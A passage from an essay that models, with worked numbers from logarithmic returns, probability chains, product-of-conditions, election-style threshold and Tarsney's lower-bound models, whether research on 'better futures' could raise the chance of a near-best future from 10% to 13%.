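If he had allowed for 10,000 times today's spending instead of 100 times, the result would have fallen only to about $11, because it depends on the logarithm of the upper limit. The result is therefore less sensitive to a bad guess about how hard a problem might be than to a bad guess about p, which changes it in proportion.

Better futures is a collection of problems, such as coups and treaties, so the argument about whole fields fits it more closely. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, and harder problems are no more valuable on average. Researchers who start with the easiest problems need about ten times as much work to get through each new range, but gain about the same benefit. He finds much the same pattern if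 they can identify the best opportunities in advance, or if they know nothing and work on everything at once. One simulation of the last case has 200 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The value of an extra unit of work falls by a factor of 1.9 as total work goes from 1,000 to 2,000 units, close to the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns predict. With only 100 problems, which cover a narrower range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.4.

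This argument requires that no single problem is far bigger than the rest and that the benefits of solving each problem add up. Neither is obviously true here. If the value of the future is a product of many factors, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose, solving one problem achieves little while society is still failing at the others.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that scientists had made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) adds that US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate despite exponentially rising spending on research, although he acknowledges that drug development may have slowed for other reasons. Both examples concern large, established fields. For new fields, Cotton-Barratt cites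 Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew as the square root of the total number of contributors in young fields, and logarithmically only in mature ones.

If square-root returns apply to work on better futures, growing from ten people to a hundred would multiply the field's achievements by about 3.2. For that growth to add 3 points, the first ten people must already have added about 1.4. Nobody has shown that they have, and the number of good contributors is a loose measure of progress.

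### Where logarithmic returns fail

The argument from ignorance weakens once people know something about a problem's structure. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project that combines a mysterious task with a routine one requiring 1,000 units of work. The project can't succeed with fewer than 1,000 units, even if someone solves the mysterious task quickly, so doubling the effort from 100 to 200 gains nothing. Several of Forethought's proposals seem to have this structure. A treaty on resources in space might need one clever idea about how to divide them, but it would also need years of drafting, lobbying and ratification in dozens of countries. Doubling the number of people working on it might then make no difference starting from ten people but a large difference starting from 1,000.

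Deadlines cause a different problem. In the fusion calculation, extra research is valuable because it brings the solution forward. If a field spends $5 billion in the year it succeeds, an extra dollar moves success forward by one five-billionth of a year, and the world gets that much more fusion power. The benefits of a near-best future don't build up year by year in this way. Extra research on how to share power helps only if it produces a good answer before lock-in that would otherwise have come too late. If researchers would have found the answer in time anyway, finding it a year sooner may gain nothing.

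Other problems are intractable because nobody has a way to start. Forethought gives the example of time travel, which the mathematician Richard Hamming considered unimportant for this reason, and judges that its own topics are more tractable. That seems right for some of them, since a lawyer could already draft an expiry clause for a treaty. It is less clearly right for the question of which moral view is correct, because philosophers have worked on it for over two thousand years and still don't agree on what would count as a solution.

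Even when each ratio is a fair average, multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer because, as Moorhouse warns, scale and tractability may depend on each other. Suppose there is an even chance that society is 90 points short of a sure near-best future and nothing can be done about it, or that it is 5 points short and doubling effort would close 10% of the gap. The average shortfall is 47.5 points and the average tractability is 5%, so multiplying them gives a gain of about 2.4 points per doubling. The true expected gain is half of 0.5 points, or 0.25, because effort works only in the case where the shortfall is small. Something like this could easily be true of better futures, where the views on which more futures count as near-best are also those on which such a future is easier to reach.

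### Forethought's guesses

Forethought compares the scale of Flourishing and Surviving by asking what happens if people close the same proportion of each shortfall. The ratio of the gains is

[S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F]

With S at 80% and F at 10%, the ratio is 4 × 9 = 36, the figure in MacAskill's illustration. The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. Across the range that Forethought considers reasonable, it runs from 1.9 (S at 65%, F at 50%) to 9,801 (S at 99%, F at 1%). Forethought settles on about 100.

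It also guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, after adjusting for the quality of the money and labour. Most people don't want to die, so spending on survival should rise as the dangers become more obvious. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about whether people put distant galaxies to good use. Forethought thinks that even within a popular subject such as autocracy, very few people work on preventing military coups that rely on AI, which may be the most useful work in that area.

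Forethought is least sure about tractability, which it puts at 10 to 100 times lower for Flourishing. The reasons for pessimism are substantial:

- People who already want to survive need only learn how large the risk is, but people who don't care about distant galaxies or digital minds would have to acquire a new concern. Some would resist, for example because they profit from AI systems that have no rights.
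- A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on controlling AI. Rights for AI systems and rules for space need governments to act, often together.
- Some of the decisions come late in an intelligence explosion, so work done now may turn out to be irrelevant or to have unexpected effects.

On the other side, Forethought argues that people can work on small present-day versions of these problems. Companies already have to choose what values to give their AI systems, and governments will soon have to settle who owns the materials mined from asteroids, which could set a precedent for who owns other star systems. Few people have a stake in them yet, so a sensible proposal might meet little opposition. Forethought is swayed most by the history of work on preventing AI takeover, which once looked just as hopeless and became tractable as researchers built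 up the field.

Forethought adds that work on better futures covers many separate areas, which are unlikely all to be intractable. This suggests that some useful work exists, but it is little evidence that the shift would be large. If the 90-point shortfall were split into eleven equal and independent parts, one for each proposal, each part would be worth about 8 points. If doubling the effort solved 10% of one part, it would add only 0.8 of a point.

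Taken at face value, the guesses imply that an extra person working on Flourishing would do about 100 times as much good. Greater neglectedness and lower tractability roughly cancel, as Forethought notes, which leaves the factor of 100 for scale. At the extremes of the ranges, the factor is 10 or 1,000. Forethought concludes only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority", presumably because it doesn't trust its own numbers very far. That caution seems sensible, and it should apply equally to any headcount based on those numbers.

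### How much tractability can vary

Forethought also uses a general argument that tractability differs much less between problems than scale or neglectedness does. Suppose doubling the effort on an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the ordinary one would be solved by a single doubling, and few large, neglected problems are that easy. For most problems worth considering, a doubling of effort should therefore solve between 1% and 100% of the problem, a range of about 100 times.

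This is hard to reconcile with the pessimistic end of Forethought's guess. If Surviving is an ordinary problem, with each doubling of effort solving 10% of it, the figure for a problem 100 times less tractable is 0.1%, well below the range. That figure would fall within the range only if doubling the present effort would solve Surviving completely.

Uncertainty about difficulty can't explain such a low figure either. A flat distribution would have to cover 100 doublings, or 30 orders of magnitude, to give 1% per doubling. A more natural way to reach 1% is to assume a 10% chance that Flourishing is an ordinary problem and a 90% chance that no realistic amount of work would help. Reaching 0.1% the same way requires 99% confidence that the work is futile. Forethought thinks people should rarely be so confident about a field in which almost nobody has worked.

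But people can have good evidence that something is difficult without having tried it. Nobody has negotiated the ownership of other galaxies, but diplomats know from experience how hard it is to get rival states to give up an advantage. To the extent that better futures depends on such agreements, we know more about its difficulty than is assumed in the argument, and a figure below 1% is easier to defend.

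### How many people a 3-point shift would take

Bentham's Bulldog counts about ten people in the field. If they all worked full-time, they would correspond to about $1 million a year on the scale that 80,000 Hours uses to compare staff with money, though $100,000 each is probably too little for salaries and overheads. If ten is right and Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, then the equivalent of only 100 to 1,000 people work on survival.

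Neither Forethought nor Bentham's Bulldog goes on to work out a headcount, but their figures allow a rough illustration. From a baseline of 10%, a 3-point shift closes about 3.3% of the gap to certainty. If each doubling closes a share s of that gap, a field that starts with N people has to grow to

N × 2^(0.033 / s)

The table treats Surviving as an ordinary problem, at 10% per doubling, and uses Forethought's range for how much less tractable Flourishing is. The last column assumes a starting effort equivalent to 1,000 people instead of ten.

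| Tractability of Flourishing compared with Surviving | Share of the gap closed per doubling | Doublings needed for 3 points | Field size needed, starting from 10 | Field size needed, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0.33 | 13 | 1,260 |
| 10 times lower | 1% | 3.3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 30 times lower | 0.33% | 10 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100 times lower | 0.1% | 33 | 108 billion | 11 trillion |

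At the optimistic end of Forethought's range, adding a few percentage points to the probability of a near-best future would take a field of about a hundred people, the size of a medium-sized research institute. At the pessimistic end, it would take more than ten times the world's population. The result depends heavily on tractability because tractability appears in the exponent. Forethought knows tractability only to within a factor of ten, and a threefold change is enough to raise the required field from a hundred people to ten thousand.

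Estimates of what a field of a given size would achieve are less dramatic. A hundred people would add 3 percentage points if tractability is 10 times lower and 0.3 if it is 100 times lower. A thousand people would add 6 points or 0.6, respectively. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the expected gain is about 1.6 points for a hundred people and about 3.3 for a thousand. On these assumptions, "a few percentage points" is a reasonable estimate for a field of a thousand, and even the shift in the pessimistic case would be worth having.

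The first row of the table is hard to believe, because it implies that three more researchers could raise the chance of a near-best future by 3 points, even if the problem is an ordinary one. The most likely source of error is the starting figure of ten, which leaves out indirect effort. Philosophers, diplomats, election monitors and people who work on AI policy all affect how the future goes, whether or not they think about near-best outcomes. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and compensates with a lower score for tractability, since other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A tractability figure taken from fields where direct effort makes up most of the total would therefore be too high for an estimate that counts only ten people.

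MacAskill and Moorhouse's minimum of one part in a million per career suggests the same conclusion. At 1% per doubling, an eleventh researcher would add 0.12 of a percentage point, more than a thousand times that minimum. If the true figure is close to the minimum and the return is still 1% per doubling, the field already contains the equivalent of about 13,000 people and would have to grow to around 130,000 to add 3 percentage points.

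New recruits may also contribute less than the people already there. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If each of the first ten people does as much as ten newcomers, hiring ninety more raises the effective size of the field from 100 to 190. That is slightly less than one doubling, and at 1% per doubling it adds 0.8 of a point instead of 3.

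The 3-point shift would also take time to achieve, because resources in Cotton-Barratt's derivation are the total ever spent on a problem, and hiring ninety people doesn't immediately multiply that total by ten. Suppose the ten people have put in 30 person-years and would otherwise add ten a year. If the field doubled in size at the start of every year, then after three years it would have accumulated 170 person-years, compared with 60 without the growth. That is 1.5 doublings, or about 1.4 points at 1% per doubling. The field would reach ten times the baseline total early in the sixth year, when it would have 640 people. If superintelligence were developed within three years, even a field that grew this fast would produce less than half the 3-point shift.

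### AI labour

AI systems that can do research might supply the missing doublings. If they did as much useful work on these questions as 10,000 people, a field that started with ten people would have doubled about ten times without having to recruit and train more. If each doubling closed 1% of the gap, that would close a tenth of it, or 9 percentage points.

Most of this would belong in the baseline, though, because a shift includes only what a special effort adds. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of one in ten already assumes that AI systems will do much of the moral philosophy, whether or not anyone makes that effort now.

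Abundant AI labour can also make early human work nearly worthless. Without AI labour, going from ten people to a hundred is 3.3 doublings. If AI systems will later contribute as much as 10,000 people before any important decision, the same ninety extra people raise the total from 10,010 to 10,100, which is about a hundredth of a doubling. If each doubling adds one percentage point, their contribution falls from about 3 points to 0.01.

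Forethought accepts that early work should often be discounted heavily because of later AI labour, but argues that it can be worth doing even after a 90% discount. That discount would cut the 3 points from a hundred people to 0.3. But applying it to the table may count the same difficulty twice, because the prospect of later AI labour is already one of Forethought's reasons for thinking that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable.

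The loss of over 99% assumes that a year of human work now and a year's worth of AI work later are interchangeable, but Forethought gives reasons to think they often aren't. Some decisions come before AI systems are capable enough to help, and some opportunities close early. An AI-assisted coup could happen at the start of an intelligence explosion, and the winners might not let anyone use superintelligent advice to question the result. By contrast, nobody has to decide who owns other galaxies until spacecraft can reach them, so work on that question now deserves a much steeper discount, unless the first rules about asteroids set a precedent.

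It is also doubtful that a huge amount of AI labour could do ten years of human work in a week. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses a widely used growth model, associated with Charles Jones, that sets no hard limit on how much research can proceed in parallel. In such a model, a fast enough increase in the number of researchers pushes the rate of technological progress towards infinity. Trammell thinks this feature misleads economists. Research on institutions probably has tighter limits than most, because it takes time to try out a new constitution or voting system and see how it fails, and to persuade voters and officials. Moral philosophy needs fewer experiments, but it is hard to check. If an AI system produced a thousand arguments about the rights of digital minds, people would still have to decide which to believe.

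Early work might have the most influence by changing how people later use AI labour. Suppose that companies and governments would by default devote 0.1% of their AI research to questions about the long-term future, and that a small team persuades them to devote 1%. Whatever the total amount of research, effort on those questions rises tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. At 1% per doubling, the team has added about 3 points, the same as ninety recruits would in a world without AI labour. A few dozen people could conceivably do this, but they would have to persuade the right companies and governments before those organisations had settled how to use their AI systems.

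## Probability models of how effort could change the outcome

A probability model links something research could influence, such as the wording of a treaty, to the chance of a near-best future, which a count of researchers can't do. Simple models can test the claim from Bentham's Bulldog by showing what would have to happen for that chance to rise from 10% to 13%. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

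### One treaty clause, step by step

The proposals that Bentham's Bulldog lists come from MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025). Some would postpone decisions that might lock in civilisation's course, for instance by restricting space settlement or slowing the intelligence explosion. MacAskill cites Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, as a precedent for agreements with expiry dates. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States, and definitive agreements came into force about nine years later.

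Other actions would improve the decisions themselves. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and require it to refuse to help with a coup. Developers could train AI systems to give morally serious advice instead of flattering their users. Donors could pay for AI systems to study the long-term future early in an intelligence explosion, when few others would. MacAskill hasn't vetted these ideas in depth, and he expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

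One proposal small enough to model in full is MacAskill's suggestion that any new law or treaty on space could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Almost all the resources humanity could ever use lie outside the solar system, and he thinks it reasonably likely that the first country or company to reach them will keep them. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance.

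For research on the clause to make a near-best future more likely, someone has to find a sound proposal, governments have to adopt it, it has to last until it matters, and it has to decide the outcome:

Shift = P(sound) × P(adopted, if sound) × P(lasts, if adopted) × P(decides, if it lasts)

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0015

or 0.15 percentage points.

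The last step assumes a larger effect than it appears to. The clause decides the outcome only if the future would be near-best with it but not without it. From a baseline of 10%, a 0.1 chance of that means a lasting clause would double the probability of a near-best future, to 20%. But the clause only sends the question of who owns the stars to an international negotiation, which could still end badly.

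Twenty routes of this size would add 3 points if each rescued different futures. Twenty are easy to find, since most of MacAskill's headings cover several separate measures. But if any of the routes would rescue the same futures, perhaps because governments willing to cooperate need only one good treaty, the total is still 0.15 points. And if a good outcome requires several measures together, one measure alone may achieve nothing.

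Small errors in the steps also multiply. Doubling all four inputs raises the result for a single clause from 0.15 points to 2.4, which is most of the shift that Bentham's Bulldog had in mind. Halving all four lowers it to 0.009 points, so twenty such routes would add less than 0.2 points. Few people could be confident that their guess at the chance of adoption is right to within a factor of two.

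#### How chains mislead

Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and it is easy to use the overall probability by mistake. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) deals with this problem in calculating the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election. The voter's state has to be tied, and that state has to decide the national result. Utah is so strongly Republican that a tie there would almost certainly mean a Democratic landslide elsewhere, and Utah's result wouldn't matter. Multiplying the chance of a tie in Utah by the ordinary chance of a close national election would therefore give far too high a figure.

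The treaty clause could have the same problem, because governments adopt weak clauses more readily than strong ones. Suppose the eventual proposal is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.19 chance of adoption and a 0.01 chance of deciding the outcome if adopted, or strong, with those two figures reversed. Each step still has an average probability of 0.1, but the chance that the clause is adopted and decides the outcome is 0.0019 instead of 0.01. The shift falls from 0.15 points to about 0.03.

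Correlation can also make a chain too pessimistic. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the great powers will be cooperative. If they are, the clause has a 0.34 chance of being adopted and, once adopted, a 0.9 chance of lasting. If they aren't, those chances are 0.02 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.3, but governments now adopt the clause mostly when the great powers are cooperative, which is also when it is likely to last. The chance of passing both steps is therefore 0.078 instead of 0.03, and the shift rises to 0.39 points.

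A chain usually leaves out some of the ways in which the work could succeed. If the treaty fails, the same research might still influence American law, give space lawyers a reason to take the issue seriously or supply a default for later negotiators. Give the research a 0.2 chance of shaping American law after a treaty has failed, with a 0.3 chance that the law lasts and a 0.03 chance that it decides the outcome. That route adds

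0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.0008

which is about 0.08 points, or half as much again as the treaty itself.

A sceptic can also lower the total by listing more steps. Adoption could require a diplomat to take up the clause, a government to sponsor it, the United States to accept it, China to accept it, and legislatures to ratify it. If each step gets an even chance, the product is about 0.03, less than a third of the original 0.1, even though each estimate seems generous. Matching 0.1 would take about 0.63 per step on average, and the later steps should probably be higher, since a clause that both powers have accepted has already overcome most of the opposition. An enthusiast can raise the total by leaving steps out. The most tempting one to omit is the chance that someone else would have proposed the clause anyway, because an even chance of that would halve the shift.

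### Several conditions at once

The chain follows one action and doesn't model the rest of the world in detail. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead consider everything that has to go right. As an illustration, they let each factor take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, then multiply the factors together to get the future's value. Their results fit a model with five factors. The average value is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, which is about 7% of the 0.48 scored by one at the 99.9th percentile.

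If 0.48 counts as the best feasible value, a near-best future has to score at least 0.43, which has a probability of a little under 0.2%. This is much lower than Bentham's Bulldog's baseline of one in ten. A probability that high would require fewer factors, factors that usually go well, or factors that tend to go well together.

A version with probabilities instead of amounts of value makes it easier to see what effort could do. Let a near-best future require five independent conditions, each of which society either meets or fails. They might be that nobody seizes permanent power, digital minds are well treated, countries divide up space sensibly, people keep revising their moral views, and nobody profits from threats. The probability of a near-best future is then

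P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each condition has a 0.63 chance, P is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. Improving just one of them enough to reach 13% means raising it from 0.63 to 0.82:

0.82 × 0.63⁴ ≈ 0.13

Improving all five together means raising each to 0.665:

0.665⁵ ≈ 0.13

Improving humanity's chance of dividing up space sensibly by 19 points would be a historic achievement. Improving each of five areas by 3.5 points would also be ambitious, because it would take five successful programmes and the improvements total about 17 points.

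These figures depend on the conditions being equally hard. If four of them each have a 0.9 chance, the fifth must have a chance of about 0.15 to give the same baseline. Raising the fifth to 0.2 is enough to add the 3 points, whereas guaranteeing one of the other four would add only 1.1. A 3-point shift is therefore much easier if there is one serious bottleneck and researchers know what it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill's long list of ways the future could go wrong is little help in finding it.

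The possible gain also depends on the number of conditions. If there are ten equally likely conditions and the baseline is 10%, each has a 0.79 chance, and guaranteeing one adds only 2.6 percentage points. With nine or more, guaranteeing any one condition adds less than 3 points. This supports Shulman's doubts about fixing one factor among very many, although a programme that improved all ten by about 2 points each could still add about 3 points to the overall probability.

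The model's main weakness is that it assumes the conditions are independent. Forethought points out that correlation between the factors can greatly increase the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average. If the five conditions at 0.63 always succeeded or failed together, the probability of meeting them all would be 63% instead of 10%. Even a 5.6% chance that one common cause determines whether all five are met would raise that probability from 10% to 13%.

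MacAskill uses this argument to support putting responsible people in positions of power. He notes that a single decision-maker could be better than many, because that person might get everything right. But the same person might also get everything wrong, and MacAskill's proposals include several measures against concentrated power. He also warns that people are poor judges of who is responsible, especially when they are judging themselves. Giving many decision-makers better advice could have some of the same effect with less danger, if the advice were good across all the issues.

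Research on a single issue does not benefit from correlation between the conditions. If all five conditions succeed or fail together and the baseline chance of success is 10%, society fails all five in nine futures out of ten. Solving the ownership of space would add nothing, because the other four conditions would still fail in those futures. Someone who expects the moral and political competence of whoever is in charge to decide everything should therefore give little weight to proposals on single issues, however sound.

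### A push towards a threshold

Society can meet most of these conditions to varying degrees. Many influences, large and small, could add up to an overall score, with a near-best future resulting if the score passes a threshold. Elections work this way, and statisticians have studied in detail the chance that a single extra vote changes the winner, which is a closely related question.

No presidential election has ever come down to one vote, and as Gelman (2005) noted in a blog post also called *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, there have been only fifty-odd elections, too few for anyone to estimate the chance by counting. Political scientists had mostly relied on theory. Gelman and colleagues started from an ordinary election forecast, based on polls, economic growth and past results, and kept track of how far such forecasts tend to miss. If the forecast for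 a candidate's vote share is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and n people vote, the chance that one vote breaks a tie is roughly

1 / (nσ√(2π)) × exp(−(μ − 0.5)² / (2σ²))

For the national popular vote in 1992, a mean vote share of 51.5%, a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points and an expected turnout of 92 million give a single vote about a 1 in 13 million chance of being decisive. Under the electoral college, which chooses the president, Gelman and colleagues estimated the chance at about 1 in 10 million for a close election and 1 in hundreds of millions for landslides such as 1972. For 2008, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, put the average at 1 in 60 million, but at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

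Close elections provide a check on such estimates. Of the 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 585 had margins of fewer than 1,000 votes, 49 of fewer than 100, and six of fewer than 10. The number of elections falls roughly in proportion to the margin, so it is reasonable to extrapolate to a single vote.

The same calculation can show what a research effort might do. Let the score have a bell-shaped distribution, with the near-best threshold t standard deviations above the average. An effort that pushes every possible future up by δ standard deviations changes the probability by

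Shift = Φ(δ − t) − Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A baseline of 10% puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and a push of 0.155 raises the probability to 13%. The table shows what the same push does from other baselines.

| Baseline probability | Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | Probability after the push | Shift in percentage points |
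|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.018% | 0.008 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 13% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 56.2% | 6.2 |
| 90% | −1.28 | 92.5% | 2.5 |

From a baseline of 1%, a gain of 3 points would take a push of 0.57 standard deviations, nearly four times as large.

In the 1992 election, 0.155 standard deviations was about 0.9 percentage points of the vote, or roughly 800,000 people switching sides. That is a large shift, but campaigns try to achieve it. If 42 equally important, independent influences determine the score, improving one of them by one of its own standard deviations also moves the score by 0.155 standard deviations. That improvement would take the influence from average to better than about 84% of what might have happened. If AI rights or the ownership of space is one of 42 such influences, a field devoted to it might conceivably improve it that much.

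But elections also show that large efforts can have small net effects. Gelman and colleagues' forecasts, which used information from a few months before the vote, were about as accurate as polls from the last few days. Campaigns spent huge sums during those months and apparently changed little overall, presumably because opposing campaigns offset much of each other's work. Once companies hope to profit from making claims in space, they could similarly offset the work of people who want to restrict those claims.

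#### Where the peak lies

The threshold model can give badly wrong probabilities if someone assumes too much certainty about where the score will fall. Under a formula that *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012) attributes to Brennan and Lomasky, a voter in an electorate of about 120 million has an infinitesimal chance of being decisive unless the expected split is extremely close to even. Brennan's version put the chance at about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for an election the size of the 2004 US presidential election. Yet in 1985 a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, according to *Casting the Decisive Vote*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

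Brennan's calculation assumes that every voter independently has the same known chance of backing a given candidate, say 50.5%. In a large electorate, the candidate's share of the vote would then be almost exactly 50.5%, making a tie practically impossible. The lawyer John Banzhaf used the same model with the chance set at exactly 50%, which gives a probability of a tie of about 1 in the square root of the number of voters. That is far too high. If the chance is instead treated as uncertain, anywhere from 40% to 60%, the probability of a tie is near 1 in the number of voters.

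Someone could make Brennan's mistake about the future by assuming that society's default values are known and certain to fall just short of what a near-best future needs. A slight increase in effort could then appear to raise the chance of success from zero to one. Because the default is actually uncertain, the chance of success rises more gradually with effort.

*Casting the Decisive Vote* also derives a minimum that requires neither a bell curve nor data. If the forecast has a single peak, then on at least one side of the 50% mark it never falls as it approaches the mark. The least it can be at the mark is the underdog's total chance of winning, pᵤ, spread evenly over half of the n possible results. So the chance of a decisive vote is at least

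2pᵤ / n

An underdog with a 10% chance gives each voter at least a 1 in 5n chance of deciding the election.

The same reasoning applies to the value of the future. A baseline of 10% means that a tenth of all possible futures have at least 90% of the best feasible value, nearly all of them between 90% and 100%. If the distribution has a single peak at a lower value, futures just below the threshold must be at least as common, per point of value, as those above it, so at least 3% of futures have values between 87% and 90% of the best feasible. An effort that added 3 points of value to every future would raise the probability of a near-best future by at least 3 points.

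This minimum no longer applies if the distribution has two peaks, one near zero and one near the top, as in Bentham's Bulldog's toy model. There might then be almost no futures between 87% and 90%, so a small general improvement would raise hardly any of them past 90%. To make much difference, an effort would have to change which of the two outcomes occurs.

Researchers have no record comparable to House elections against which to check these estimates. They can't count the civilisations that narrowly missed a near-best future, and they can't measure the spread of possible scores or the size of a push. Even with real election data, Gelman and colleagues trusted only the broad pattern of their results for landslides, because the exact figures depended on the far tail of the forecast. The estimates for baselines of 1% and below also depend on the far tail, and there are no data to constrain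 them.

### Dividing up what humanity could do

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney estimates the effect of a $1 million grant to reduce existential risk, but doesn't describe a mechanism. He wants a figure so cautious that hardly anyone could call it too high. He first imagines that all of humanity spends the next thousand years trying only to survive that period. He thinks it very safe to assume that this would raise the probability of survival by at least one percentage point.

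Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year put in 10¹³ hours a year, or 10¹⁶ over the thousand years. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours. If every hour contributes equally, the grant raises the probability by

0.01 × (20,000 / 10¹⁶) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

or two chances in a hundred trillion.

Tarsney's figure is for survival, but the method works just as well for near-best futures. A thousand researchers working for ten years would put in 20 million hours. If humanity's entire effort could raise the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point, and every hour contributed equally, these researchers would raise it by two billionths of a point, less than a billionth of the gain Bentham's Bulldog had in mind.

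The result isn't evidence against him, though, because Tarsney designed the method to give a lower bound, which rules out smaller effects if its assumptions hold but doesn't rule out larger ones. Tarsney calls his figure "almost certainly far too pessimistic" and thinks that raising it by several orders of magnitude would be justifiable, because returns usually diminish and earlier work can help for more of the thousand years. He notes that other published estimates imply effects of up to 10⁻⁷ for the same grant, five million times his own estimate.

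If returns are logarithmic instead of equal, each doubling of total effort contributes the same amount. Suppose again that ten people have worked for three years each, or 60,000 hours in total. Going from there to 10¹⁶ hours takes about 37 doublings, so if humanity's full effort is worth one point, each doubling adds about 0.027 points. The thousand researchers bring the total from 30 person-years to 10,030, which is 8.4 doublings and adds about 0.22 points. That is a hundred million times their effect under equal returns, although the assumed value of humanity's full effort is the same.

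On those terms, the thousand researchers would add 3 points if humanity's full effort could add about 13. Many people would find that easy to believe, since it means that a thousand years of undivided effort would raise the chance of a near-best future only from 10% to 23%. But this extends the rule far beyond the fields of ordinary size in which people have, at best, observed it. The estimate also depends on how much relevant work has already been done. If earlier work by philosophers, diplomats and others amounts to 300,000 person-years, the thousand researchers add less than a twentieth of a doubling, and the shift falls to about 0.03 points, even if humanity's full effort would add 13.

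Tarsney acknowledges that someone could also argue for a figure below the bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ if society is so chaotic that nobody can predict the effects of their actions even over decades. The same would follow if the long-term course of events is already almost fixed. A bound for survival doesn't automatically apply to near-best futures, because nearly everyone can recognise extinction but people disagree about which futures are near-best. If humanity spent a thousand years pursuing the wrong ideal, the probability of a near-best future could fall.

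#### How quickly the effect fades

The rest of Tarsney's model is about whether a change lasts. Something may eventually happen after which it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. A civilisation that survived might be destroyed later, or another species might replace one that died out. If such events occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. The expected value of an action that raises the probability of a good state by p is then

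EV = p × ∫ v(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where v(t) is the value per year of being in the good state instead of the bad one. Tarsney counts t from a thousand years ahead. In one version of the model, humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light, so v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and v(t) is constant.

He compares the $1 million grant with spending the same sum on public health in poor countries, which he expects to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. With p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the existential-risk grant does more good if r is below about 0.000135 a year and humanity settles space. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or roughly one such event in 80 million years. With space settlement, lowering r from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 multiplies the value of the grant by about 10,000.

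The effect of improving institutions or values may fade faster than the effect of averting extinction. Tarsney suggests that people could more easily undo such an improvement, or make it later anyway if the first attempt failed. Both problems apply to the treaty clause. Its 0.3 chance of lasting corresponds to an r of 2.4% a year if it has to hold for 50 years, because e⁻¹·² is about 0.3. To keep the same chance over a thousand years, r can be no more than 0.12%. These figures also ignore the chance that governments would have agreed on something similar later. The estimate therefore depends heavily on lock-in, because a clause that has to survive only until someone makes a permanent decision about space has a far better chance than one that has to survive indefinitely.

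Tarsney also finds that a tiny shift in probability can be very valuable. If r is one in 100,000, his grant is worth over 30,000 times as much as the health programme, even though the grant would almost certainly change nothing. He worries about relying on such tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and thinks the case for longtermism may depend on a willingness to do so. A shift of a few percentage points would avoid this worry, which makes such an estimate appealing but isn't evidence that it is correct.

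### What 3 points would require

All four models can produce a shift of 3 percentage points without an impossible input, but they demand different things of the world.

| Model | What would raise the probability from 10% to 13% | What the answer depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of steps | Twenty routes worth 0.15 points each | Whether the routes rescue different futures, and how often a lasting measure decides the outcome |
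| Product of five conditions | One condition raised from 0.63 to 0.82, or all five to 0.665 | Whether one condition is a bottleneck, and whether the conditions are independent |
| Threshold on a bell curve | A push of 0.155 standard deviations | The baseline, and how widely outcomes vary |
| Share of humanity's effort, for a thousand people over ten years | A gain of about 13 points from humanity's full effort, with logarithmic returns | How quickly returns diminish, and how much relevant work already exists |

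Converting an estimate from one model to another can show that a guess only looked reasonable in its original form. The treaty clause's 0.15 points is equivalent to raising one of the five conditions from 0.631 to 0.640, or to a push of 0.0085 standard deviations, which in the 1992 election would have been about a twentieth of a percentage point of the vote. It doesn't seem absurd that good research on space law could improve humanity's chance of dividing up space sensibly by one percentage point. Adding 3 points to the probability of a near-best future would require improving that chance by 19 points, which is much harder to believe. So even if the treaty clause is plausible, it is doubtful that work on any one issue would add 3 points, unless that issue is the bottleneck.

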